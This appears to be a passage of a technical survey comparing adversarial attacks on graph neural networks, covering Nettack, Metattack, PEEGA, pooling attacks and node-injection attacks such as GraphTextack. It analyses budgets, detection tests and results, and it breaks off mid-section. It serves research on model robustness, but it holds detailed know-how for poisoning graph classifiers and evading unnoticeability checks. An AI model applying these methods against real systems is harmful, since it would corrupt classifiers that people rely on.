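$$\alpha\approx1+|\mathcal{D}|\left[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal{D}}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

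The test fits one power law to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both sets of degrees pooled together. With $l$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda=2\left[l(\text{original})+l(\text{altered})-l(\text{pooled})\right].$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero when one power law fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack accepts an edge change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This threshold corresponds to a critical p-value of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.05, so two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

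This is less strict than it sounds, because the altered graph is the original with a few degrees moved up or down, not an independent sample. Nearly all of the two lists of degrees therefore match exactly.

The rule for words always allows deletions. An added word must fit with the words already in the paper, judged by which words have appeared together elsewhere in the data. Zügner and colleagues describe this as a random walk from word to word, but after cancelling a common factor the condition for adding word $i$ to paper $u$ is

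$$\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\frac12\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}.$$

$S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper. $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together in some paper, and $d_j$ here is the number of different words that have occurred with $j$. Specialised words therefore count for more than common ones.

For example, suppose a paper has three words with 10, 20 and 1,000 such partners. The right-hand side is then $\frac12(0.1+0.05+0.001)=0.0755$. A new word that has occurred only with the first word scores 0.1 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the other two scores 0.051 and fails. The rule compares each addition only with the original words, so an attacker may still add two words that have never appeared together.

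Without the rule, the words Nettack altered most often in Cora-ML's papers on neural networks included "david", which no original paper in that class contained. With the rule, they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". The attack still succeeded on the surrogate when both limits applied.

### Accuracy on the targets after retraining

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of American political blogs labelled liberal or conservative. They kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which had 2,810, 2,110 and 1,222 nodes respectively. In each of five random splits, they trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop training.

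They then chose 40 targets from the test nodes that had been classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin between the correct class and the next most likely class, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its number of neighbours plus 2. After each attack, they trained a new model on the altered graph and checked whether it classified the target correctly.

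| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gradient sign method | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

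The numbers are the share of targets classified correctly. Column Network is another graph neural network, and DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges without using node features. The changes carried over to both, although Nettack computed them on a surrogate of a different design. A direct attack could do considerable damage even when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph nearest to the target, but an influencer attack needed about 75%.

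The drop from 0.90 to 0.01 is less impressive given the budget. A target with $d$ neighbours can receive $d+2$ false ones, enough to outnumber the real ones, and with that budget even random edges to other classes lowered the GCN's accuracy to 0.61. Random edges did far more damage on PolBlogs, probably because it has only two classes, so every false edge favours the same wrong class. The gradient sign method, which Zügner and colleagues adapted from attacks on images, came within two percentage points of Nettack on Cora-ML.

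Far smaller budgets can be enough. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) tried every single-edge change at each target in Cora, with the GCN's weights fixed. Adding one edge was enough to cause an error for 79.57% of nodes. By comparison, Nettack's budget would be seven or eight changes for a paper in Cora-ML with the average number of neighbours, which is between five and six.

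The influencer attack was much weaker, leaving 0.67 of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified, more than random edges at the target did. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk classified more targets correctly after the influencer attack (0.91) than before it (0.63).

### How much the word changes contribute

The evidence that a joint attack beats an attack on edges alone comes from a separate test on Cora-ML. Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack with edge changes only, feature changes only, and both, and plotted the average surrogate loss against the number of changes. Changing edges raised the loss more than changing features, and changing both raised it most. The joint attack needed only around three changes to cause a misclassification. Every change counted as one unit in all three versions, so the joint attack's advantage didn't come from making more changes.

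But the test measures the surrogate's loss with fixed weights, which is what Nettack tries to raise, rather than the accuracy of a retrained GCN. The accuracy results don't include an edge-only or feature-only Nettack attack on the GCN, so they don't show how many of the errors depended on the words. With accuracy already down to 0.01, there would also be very little room for a difference to show.

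Interaction between edge and feature changes probably doesn't explain much of the joint attack's lead on the surrogate either, because in a direct attack the attacker can't add harmful words to a new neighbour. The simpler explanation is that Nettack had more changes to choose from, and once it had used the best edges, changing a word was sometimes better than changing another edge.

*DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports something close to the missing edge-only test. It ran direct Nettack with edge changes only and retrained the GCN each time. In one set of results, accuracy on the targets was 54.8% after one change, 12.0% after three and 3.6% after five. In another, it fell from 28.6% to 1.2%. In a third, it was still 59.4% after five changes. The targets and budgets differ from those in the 2018 experiment, but edge changes alone can evidently bring a GCN's accuracy close to zero in some cases.

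Tests of feature-only attacks also mostly suggest that changing features does less damage than changing edges. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, found that Nettack had a modest effect when it changed only features and a larger one when it changed both. They didn't report an edge-only run, so the extra damage may have come entirely from the edges. *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (2022) compared targeted attacks on features, on structure and on both. It raised the perturbation rate for feature attacks up to 100, compared with 10 for structure attacks, because feature attacks had less effect.

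In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran several attacks under common conditions, including what they call feature-attack variants. With a budget of one, the feature variant of Nettack caused errors on 33.47% of targets for a retrained GCN on Cora, exactly the same as the edge version. It's hard to see why changing one word would do as much damage as changing one edge, since the earlier tests found features much weaker. The match would be less surprising if the feature variants also changed edges, which the description of the experiment leaves open.

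PolBlogs can't settle the matter because its blogs come without text. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) uses the same three datasets and notes that PolBlogs has no attributes in its experiments. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) leaves PolBlogs out of a comparison of feature similarity for the same reason.

A GCN still needs some matrix $X$ as input. The usual substitute is the identity matrix, which gives each node one feature that no other node has. *Robust Graph Structure Learning with the Alignment of Features and Adjacency Matrix* (2023) lists 1,222 features for PolBlogs, the same as the number of blogs in the largest connected component, which suggests that it used the identity matrix. If Zügner and colleagues did the same, no two features ever occur together, so the word rule would block every addition. A direct attacker could then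 change the features only by deleting the target's single feature. The fall from 0.93 to 0.06 is best read as the result of a structure attack.

### What later tests found

Many later papers use Nettack as a baseline but switch off its feature changes. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) describes an edge-only version and a version that changes both edges and attributes, and uses the first. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also limits Nettack to edge changes, to compare it fairly with other structure attacks. A low accuracy "under Nettack" in this literature is therefore often the result of edge changes alone, not of a joint attack.

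As a structure attack, Nettack works well on graphs like those it was designed for. Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks on undefended models, and Nettack had the best average rank on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. It ranked second worst on two networks of Wikipedia pages with low homophily. On one of these, Squirrel, Nettack made a fixed GCN misclassify only 1.87% of targets with one edge change, while a simpler gradient attack called FGA reached 62.40%.

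Nettack is also slow. Attacking 50 PubMed targets with a budget of five took 29 minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for SGA, an attack that searches only the part of the graph around the target. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Nettack couldn't finish all the tests within the 120-hour limit.

Ngo and colleagues criticise the 2018 experiment for reporting no standard deviations and for choosing its 40 targets without regard to how many neighbours they have. In their own tests, with budgets of one to five changes, attacks caused errors on only 5% to 28% of well-connected targets. Zügner and colleagues had found that just 5% of targets with more than 100 neighbours were still classified correctly after an attack. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 budget grew with the target's number of neighbours, allowing more than 100 changes for such a node. The 2018 results therefore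 don't show how hard it is to attack well-connected nodes with only a few changes. Nettack was also tested on Column Network and DeepWalk, so Ngo and colleagues are mistaken in saying that it was tested only on a GCN.

Nettack's degree test has held up less well than the attack itself. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined it along with three other statistical tests. They used a different structure attack on Cora to generate four times as many false edges as they needed, then kept the ones that disturbed each test least. This lowered the scores on the four tests by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. When the edges were chosen to evade the likelihood-ratio test that Nettack uses, the attack became slightly stronger.

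Jo and colleagues also found that the scores stay near zero until the number of false edges reaches 5% to 12% of the number of original edges. Five per cent of Cora's edges is about 270, and a Nettack attack on a typical paper changes fewer than ten. Nettack's own threshold is much stricter than the conventional one in this comparison, and without it the degree distribution drifts measurably. Even so, a defender who looked only at the overall degree distribution would have little chance of spotting an attack on a single paper.

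*DeepInsight* (2021) derives from Nettack's formulas that the attack tends to link the target to nodes with few neighbours, because the GCN gives more weight to those nodes' features. A defender can search for this pattern around individual nodes even if the graph as a whole looks normal.

Nettack's two tests also check edges and words separately, so neither measures whether a paper's words resemble those of the papers it is linked to. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* found that attackers mostly add edges between nodes with very dissimilar features. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposes that an attack should also preserve the distribution of similarity between neighbours. This requirement would constrain a joint attacker more than two separate tests do, although an attacker who can edit words could also change them to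 make a false edge look natural.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) raises the more basic problem that enough false edges can change a node's correct class. It tested Nettack and other attacks, using their full budgets, against a perceptron on synthetic graphs, where the best possible classification is known. The perceptron ignores edges, so its predictions never changed, but in a large share of cases the new edges had changed the node's correct class. If the same happens on real graphs, some of the errors recorded under a budget of $d+2$ may not be errors. For example, a paper that cites six papers in its own field and, after an attack, eight in another might reasonably belong to the other field.

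## How the budget is counted: tests in which the combined attack lost and won

On Nettack's surrogate, changing words and edges together did more damage than changing edges alone, even though every change counted as one unit of the budget. A year later Zügner and Günnemann, who had both co-written Nettack, ran a similar comparison with Metattack, a global poisoning attack that tries to raise the error on all the unlabelled papers. In that test, the combined version was slightly weaker than changing edges alone.

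### Metattack: a gradient through the whole of training

A poisoning attack is a problem on two levels. The attacker chooses a graph, the victim trains a model on it, and the damage depends on the weights $\theta^*$ that come out of the training:

$$\max_{(A',X')}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X')\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X')\big).$$

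$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss on the labelled papers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the unlabelled ones, whose true classes the attacker doesn't know. In the Meta-Self variant, the attacker first trains a model on the clean graph and uses the model's predictions in place of the missing labels.

Nettack avoids the inner problem by keeping the surrogate's weights fixed. Metattack estimates how each edge would change the training itself. Gradient descent is a sequence of small steps, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(A))$, and the graph enters every one of them. Differentiating a step with respect to $A$ gives

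$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(A)).$$

The attacker follows this chain through all $T$ steps (100 in the experiments) and ends up with the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}\right].$$

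The term $\partial f/\partial A$ is the effect of an edge on predictions with the weights fixed, and the product after it is the edge's effect through changes in the weights. Metattack multiplies the meta-gradient of each pair of papers by $1-2a_{uv}$, which reverses the sign where an edge already exists, because that edge can only be deleted. It then adds or deletes the edge between the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process.

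Most of the damage comes from the attack's effect on the trained weights. Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and tested each combination of clean and altered graph and weights. Weights trained on the clean graph classified 83% of papers correctly on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the altered graph classified only 52% correctly, even on the clean graph. An attack that takes less computation and ignores the effect on the weights did not raise the GCN's error on Citeseer, which was 28.2% with 10% of the edges changed and 28.5% with no attack.

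### The test in which adding features weakened the attack

Zügner and Günnemann report the comparison with features in an appendix. They used Citeseer because its features are binary, so Metattack can score a word in the same way as an edge. The graph was the version used in the Nettack tests, with 2,110 papers and 3,757 edges. The budget was 10% of the number of edges, about 375 changes, and changing a word counted the same as changing an edge. At each step the combined attack changed the edge or word with the highest meta-gradient score. They ran the attacks on five random splits of the data and trained each target model ten times per attack.

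| Error on unlabelled papers, Citeseer | GCN | Column Network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.5% ± 0.9 | 28.3% ± 0.8 |
| Metattack, edges only | 38.6% ± 1.0 | 35.3% ± 0.7 |
| Metattack, edges and features | 37.2% ± 1.1 | 34.2% ± 0.7 |

The spreads are 95% confidence intervals for the mean. The gap is 1.4 percentage points for the GCN and 1.1 for the Column Network. Each gap is larger than the spread of either result, but the intervals overlap for both models. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points for the GCN and 1.0 for the Column Network, so the GCN's gap falls just within the margin and the Column Network's just exceeds it. The two models also aren't independent tests, because both trained on the same altered graphs. The results are good evidence that the words gave no noticeable help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

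The paper doesn't report how many of the 375 changes were to words, but its other results allow a rough estimate. When the attack changed only edges, the GCN's error was 34.6% after 5% of them had changed and 38.6% after 10%. An error of 37.2% is about two thirds of the way between these figures, which corresponds to roughly 310 changed edges. The combined attack must therefore have made about 65 word changes if those had no effect on the error, and more if they had some.

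Zügner and Günnemann attribute the result to counting an edge change and a word change equally against the budget. They expect an edge change to do more damage, so they suggest that future work weight the two differently. This explains why allowing word changes didn't help the attack, but not why it could weaken the attack, since the attacker was free to ignore words and change 375 edges, as the inclusion argument assumes. Metattack changed words because it scored those changes above the best remaining edge change, and those scores apparently predicted the final error poorly.

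### How more choice can lead to a worse attack

The greedy search, which Metattack shares with Nettack, may be one reason the combined attack lost. Suppose the attacker is allowed two changes. Changing one particular word does 3 units of damage, and changing any other word does at most 1. Each of two edges does 2 by itself, but the second does 5 once the first is in place. A greedy attacker limited to edges does $2+5=7$ units of damage. If the same attacker can also change words, it takes the word first and then one edge, for a total of $3+2=5$.

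Effects like this do occur between edges. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found pairs of edges in Cora-ML where flipping either one moves the loss one way and flipping both moves it the other way. Their attack, which doesn't use gradients, keeps a population of complete sets of edge changes, discards the less damaging sets, and recombines and randomly alters the rest. With a budget of 10%, it cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 42.0%, while PRBCD, the strongest gradient-based attack in the comparison, cut it only to 58.5%. These are evasion attacks on edges, so the numbers don't carry over to Metattack. Still, a difference of 16 points between two ways of searching the same set of attacks makes it plausible that an imperfect search could account for 1.4 points.

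Gradients are another source of error, and had already proved a poor guide to edges in the Nettack tests. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied Metattack-style attacks and found that the gradient often changes considerably as an edge goes from 0 to 1. The gradient also depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. Over 500 retrainings, one edge had an average gradient of about 0.007 and another about 0.004, but the values varied so much that a single run could rank them in the wrong order.

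Liu and colleagues reduced both errors by sampling the gradient at several points between 0 and 1 for the 64 most promising edges, and by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier steps. With a third correction, for noise in the features, their attack lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points more than Meta-Self on average. This difference is roughly the size of the gap on Citeseer, although their attack changed only edges and had a 5% budget.

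Noisy scores are a bigger problem when there are more candidates. Citeseer has about 2.2 million pairs of papers and 7.8 million word entries, so allowing word changes makes the candidate list more than four times as long. The attack always takes the top score, and in a longer list that score is more likely to belong to a change whose value the gradient has overestimated. Nettack is less prone to this error because, with its weights fixed, it calculates the effect of each edge exactly. This may be part of why its combined version won.

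The surrogate may also explain why the combined attack did worse. Metattack computes its changes on a linear GCN and then tests them on two nonlinear models, so the combined attack may have done more damage on the surrogate but transferred less well. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that such an attacker has only the surrogate's gradient to guide it. Publishing the surrogate's loss for both versions would show which explanation is right. If the combined attack also did less damage on the surrogate, the search was at fault, and if it did more, the changes to the word features didn't transfer.

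Finally, the attacker maximises a loss against guessed labels, while the table counts errors against true ones. When Zügner and Günnemann gave Metattack the true labels, the GCN's error under the edge-only attack rose from 38.6% to 40.1%, a difference that is again about as large as the gap between the attacks. The choice of loss can matter much more. In one test by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, the same evolutionary search left a GCN with 68.8% accuracy when it maximised the usual likelihood-based loss and 42.0% when it minimised accuracy directly, because the usual loss also increases when wrong predictions become more wrong, which doesn't lower accuracy.

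### Making a molecule classifier keep the wrong atoms

The combined attack did win in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, by Haoteng Tang and colleagues. The attacked models classify whole graphs, such as molecules and proteins. To produce one label from many nodes, these models use a pooling layer, which scores each node and passes only the highest-scoring nodes to the final layers.

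The attack aims at this selection. Its surrogate scores the nodes with

$$s=\hat{A}\,(\hat{A}XW)\,\theta,$$

where $W$ and $\theta$ are trained weights and $s$ holds one number per node. For each node that the layer would keep, the attacker looks for changes that make the original score minus the new score as large as possible. Suppose four atoms score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the layer keeps two. If the attacker pushes the first atom's score down to 2, the layer keeps the second and third atoms instead, and the classifier never receives the atom that mattered most.

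The algorithm goes through the kept nodes from the highest score down. At each one, it adds or deletes the edge with the largest usable gradient and shifts the node's features a little in the direction that lowers its score. Because the attack targets the pooling score, the attacker does not need to differentiate the rest of the network. However, the loss does not depend on the molecule's class, so the attack can change which nodes are kept and still leave the prediction correct.

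Edges and features have separate limits. At most 5% of the entries of $A$ may change, a further limit restricts how far the overall pattern of connections may drift, and the features may change by at most 0.05 in total. The 5% limit is looser than it sounds. A molecule with 16 atoms and 16 bonds has 256 entries in $A$, and each bond fills two of them, so the 5% limit allows changes to six bonds. The limit on features, taken literally, is very tight, because 0.05 is a twentieth of the change needed to turn a single 0 into a 1.

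Tang and colleagues compared the three kinds of attack on AIDS and BZR, two collections of molecules. Changing edges did more damage than changing features, and changing both did the most. They say edge changes are stronger because an edge appears or disappears completely, while a feature only shifts. But the limits on edge and feature changes were so different that the results reflect those limits as much as any difference between the two inputs.

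The combined attack's lead is also unsurprising, since its feature changes were in addition to its edge changes. The paper plots the error rate against the percentage of edges changed, which shows whether an attacker who can already edit edges gains anything from being able to edit features as well. It doesn't show whether an attacker with limited resources should divide them between edges and features.

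Feature changes might help even under a shared budget. In a separate test, the damage from edge changes rose quickly until about 5% of the edges had changed and hardly at all after that. Past that point, an attacker gains little from changing more edges, so even weak feature changes could add more damage. A control run that used the feature allowance for extra edge changes would have tested this.

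BZR is also too small for fine comparisons. Only a tenth of its 405 molecules formed the test set, so each test molecule accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. In the paper's main tests, the attack lowered the accuracy of one target model, SAG, from 87.5% to 85.0%, a difference of one molecule, and a random attack did the same. The accuracy of the other target, HGP-SL, fell from 90.0% to 82.5%, a difference of three molecules. The AIDS dataset has about 200 test molecules and gives clearer results. HGP-SL's accuracy there fell from 98.5% to 78.5% under the attack, compared with 92.5% under the random attack. The results for attacking edges, features or both appear only as curves without error bars.

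Later work on graph classifiers has moved to counting changed edges and changed features together under one limit, as in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Wang, Chang and colleagues also object that the pooling attack loses its strength when the attacker doesn't know the model, because many graph classifiers average or sum over all nodes and have no node selection to disrupt.

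### An attack without labels, and the price of a word

The most informative test of prices comes from an attack called PEEGA. Li, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, designed it for an attacker who sees only the words and the edges, with no labels, weights or predictions. Write $M=\hat{A}^2X$ for the words averaged twice over the neighbours in the original graph, and $M'$ for the same quantity after the attack. PEEGA maximises

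$$\sum_v\|M'_v-M_v\|_p+\lambda\sum_v\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}_v}\|M'_v-M_u\|_p.$$

The sum on the left moves each paper away from its own original average. The sum on the right moves it away from the original averages of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_v$. These neighbours mostly belong to the same class as the paper, so they substitute for the missing labels. The weight $\lambda$ was at most 0.03 in the experiments, and $p$ sets how the formula measures distance.

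PEEGA's objective contains no trained weights, so the attacker never has to train a model. On Cora, PEEGA took 19 seconds, compared with 439 for Metattack. With a budget of 10% of the edges, PEEGA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.3%, while Metattack lowered it to 72.8%. On Citeseer, PEEGA did slightly better than Metattack, lowering accuracy to 66.2% compared with 67.3%.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the objective treats all words alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only some of Cora's words may be relevant to a paper's class. Changing an irrelevant word moves $M'$ as far as changing a relevant one, even though a trained model may give the irrelevant word almost no weight.

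PEEGA uses a single budget for edge and word changes and chooses them greedily, as Metattack does. Li and colleagues tested it changing only words, only edges, and both. When edge and word changes counted equally against the budget, the combined attack was almost exactly as effective as the edge attack, and they concluded that the word changes contributed little. Their explanation is close to the one for Metattack, that a changed word alters one entry in one paper's features, while a changed edge alters how whole sets of features spread.

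They then did what Zügner and Günnemann had left for future work and made words cheaper. The budget became

$$\|A'-A\|_0+\beta\,\|X'-X\|_0\le\delta,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the changes and $\beta$ is the price of a word relative to an edge. PEEGA divides each word's score by $\beta$ before comparing it with the edges, so at $\beta=0.1$ a word wins if its score is more than a tenth of the best edge's. Li and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 on Cora. The attack used fewer words and more edges as words became dearer, while the GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose. They read this as showing that a mixture of words and edges is the most effective attack when the price is right.

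The right-hand part of the curve supports them. At a moderate $\beta$, the mixture beat PEEGA's result at $\beta=1$, which was about as good as using edges alone. The left-hand part points to a flaw in the attack. Making each word change use less of the budget can't weaken a perfect attacker, because every set of changes that fit the budget before still fits. Accuracy under the best attack should therefore never be higher at $\beta=0.1$ than at a middling value, yet under PEEGA it was. When word changes used very little of the budget, PEEGA apparently made many that moved the averages without changing many predictions. This is the same kind of failure as on Citeseer, but here equal weights can't be the cause, because the weights were as unequal as the experiment allowed.

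### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

| | Metattack | Pooling attack | PEEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify papers | Classify molecules | Classify papers |
| Time of attack | Before training | After training | Before training |
| Budget | One total, equal prices | Separate limits | One total, equal prices, then cheaper words |
| Combined attack against edges only | Slightly weaker | Stronger | About equal, then stronger at moderate prices |

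How much of the budget a changed word uses has to be decided independently of the experiment's results. Making a changed edge use more because it does more damage would be circular, since amounts that matched damage exactly would make the two inputs look equally useful by construction. Basing the amounts on what the attacker has to do avoids this, for example by comparing the effort of rewriting a profile with that of getting another account to accept a connection.

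Methods already exist for budgets that count some changes more than others. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), changing an edge uses between 1 and 5 units of the attacker's total budget, depending on the edge. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends existing robustness guarantees to budgets in which the user sets how much each change counts.

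The notation can also make edge and feature changes count differently. In an undirected graph, each edge fills two entries of $A$, so a budget that counts changed entries counts an edge as two changes and a word as one. Nettack's formula avoids this by counting each pair once, and Zügner and Günnemann correct for it explicitly. As written, the budgets of Wang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues don't, although Li and colleagues describe the two kinds of change as counting equally. If each edge had counted as two changes in the Citeseer test, a budget of 375 would have allowed about 187 edges, and the edge attack would have raised the GCN's error to about 34.6% instead of 38.6%.

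Separate limits on feature and edge changes are reasonable when the two abilities are separate, as when one password gives access to profiles and another to connections. Heijmans and colleagues suggest such limits for their planned tests on money laundering, with each update brought back within its own budget. To test whether combining the two kinds of change is itself useful under these limits, researchers need to give the edge-only attacker extra edge changes that use as much budget in total as the feature changes.

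The search also needs a safeguard. An attacker who may change both edges and words can run the edge-only search and the combined search, compare the results on the surrogate, and submit the better one. This takes about twice the computing time and guarantees that being allowed to change words never makes the attack worse on the surrogate. Neither Metattack nor PEEGA includes such a step. If the submitted attack still did worse than the edge-only attack on the real target, the cause would have to be poor transfer or chance.

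None of these precautions measures the interaction between words and edges, because a combined attack and an edge attack generally pick different edges. To get the four scores in the interaction formula, a researcher would have to split the finished combined attack into its edge changes and its word changes, then train a separate model on each version of the graph. On Citeseer, this would show whether Metattack's word changes made its edge changes less effective or only used up budget that could have gone to better edge changes.

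## GraphTextack: adding new nodes with chosen text and edges

An attacker who adds new nodes has to supply both their features and their edges, so node injection is inherently a joint attack. Metattack and PEEGA, by contrast, could have used their whole budget on edges and left the words unchanged. Node injection is also more practical than editing existing data. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *TDGIA* that a paper's citations are hard to change after publication, while publishing fake papers is relatively easy.

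The existing matrices stay as they are, and the attacker adds rows and columns to them:

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A&E\\E^\top&O\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\X_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

$E$ holds the edges between old and new nodes, $O$ the edges among the new nodes, and $X_{\text{new}}$ the new nodes' features.

The earlier three-part sum applies if we treat the new node as already in the graph, with no edges and every feature at zero. Changing its features without adding edges doesn't affect any other node, so the feature part is zero. Adding edges while its features are still zero only changes the weights of existing nodes, mostly by lowering them. Any effect the new node's features have on other nodes therefore belongs to the interaction part.

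This result depends partly on the imagined node starting with zeros as its features. If it had started with a random paper's text, adding its edges would already have done some damage, and the sum would count that damage under edges. Experiments can show how much an attacker gains by choosing the features well in addition to the edges, which is more useful to know.

### Earlier attacks: features first or edges first

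AFGSM chooses the features first. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, designed it as a targeted poisoning attack that adds nodes one at a time. It uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack and assumes that one new node barely changes the edge counts of the old ones. Under that assumption, giving the new node word $i$ changes the rival class's lead at the target by

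$$a(e)\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}),$$

where $a(e)$ is the new node's weight in the target's score and depends only on its edges $e$. This weight is never negative, so the edges affect how much a word matters but not whether it helps. AFGSM can therefore list the helpful words once. For each new node it draws about as many of them as an average paper contains, avoiding pairs of words that never occur together in the data, and then picks the best edges for a node with those words.

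With one target and one rival class, this order weakens the attack only slightly. It could weaken a global attack more, because words that harm one class may support another, so the best words depend on where the edges go.

Wang and colleagues allowed 10 new nodes and 20 edges per target. AFGSM lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy on 50 Cora targets from 92.8% to 30.4%, or to 21.2% when the surrogate was also retrained after each new node. New nodes with random features and random edges lowered it only to 86.8%.

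Wang and colleagues also tested a version that optimised only the edges and gave each new node features sampled at random from the original graph. It still worked but was clearly weaker. They contrast this with Nettack, where features mattered little, and attribute the difference to how much text each attack controls. Nettack can change an existing paper's words only slightly, whereas an attacker who adds a new node can choose nearly all of its words.

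TDGIA, a global evasion attack, chooses the edges first. It scores each target $v$ by

$$\lambda_v=\frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}}+\frac{k_2}{\deg(v)},$$

where $d$ is the most edges a new node may have and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fixed weights. The score is highest for targets with few neighbours, which are the easiest to move. TDGIA also favours targets on which the surrogate is confident. After adding the edges, it optimises the new nodes' features by gradient descent, and it repeats both steps for each batch of nodes.

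Zou and colleagues' attack, TDGIA, chooses the new nodes' edges first and then their features, so that it can handle large graphs. This order lets the features adapt to the edges, but not the reverse. On a citation graph of 659,574 papers, they added 500 nodes and tested the attack on 12 defended models from a 2020 competition. Average accuracy, weighted toward the most robust models, fell from 68.57% to 60.49%. The competition's best attack had lowered it to 64.87%.

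*GANI* (2022) generates features first, from statistics of the data, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to pick the neighbours. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) warns that generating features before edges may weaken the coordination between them.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) provides the best test of that coordination. The attacker adds one node with one edge after the model has been trained. The attack has two versions. OPTI optimises the features and the edge at the same time, starting from scratch for each target. G-NIA is a pre-trained neural network that generates the features first, then uses them to score the possible edges. Both parts are trained together on a single loss.

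| Share of targets misclassified by a GCN | Reddit posts | Amazon products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.15% | 21.01% | 22.04% |
| OPTI, both at once | 100% | 98.60% | 86.97% |
| G-NIA, features and then the edge | 99.90% | 98.76% | 85.55% |

So choosing features and edges at once was hardly better than choosing them in turn, and G-NIA was about 500 times faster. Taking the features into account when choosing edges mattered more. When Tao and colleagues made G-NIA score edges without the features, the misclassification rate on Reddit fell from 99.90% to 62%.

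A drop that large is a little surprising, because G-NIA can link the new node only to the target or one of its neighbours. Nodes in this graph average 3.7 neighbours, so there are usually only about five options. A scorer without access to the features could still have learned to link directly to the target, so some of the drop may come from that version training poorly.

### How GraphTextack searches

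GraphTextack, by Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, attacks text-attributed graphs, in which each node has a text such as an abstract or a product description. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a graph neural network uses as the node's features. The attack is global and poisons the data before training. The attacker sees the target model's predicted probabilities but not its weights, and doesn't train a surrogate.

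GraphTextack adds new nodes to the graph one at a time. For each one, it starts with a population of 30 random candidates, each made up of a class and a list of existing nodes to link to. The number of links follows the distribution of edges per node in the original graph. For its features, the new node receives the embedding of a randomly drawn existing node of the chosen class. Where labels are missing, the attacker can use the target model's predictions.

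The attack therefore doesn't write any text. To choose a new node's features, it only picks a class, from seven on Cora or three on PubMed. The borrowed features fit in with the rest of the data, although a defender could look for duplicates if the attacker also copied the text unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive way of generating features might improve the attack.

A fitness function ranks the candidates:

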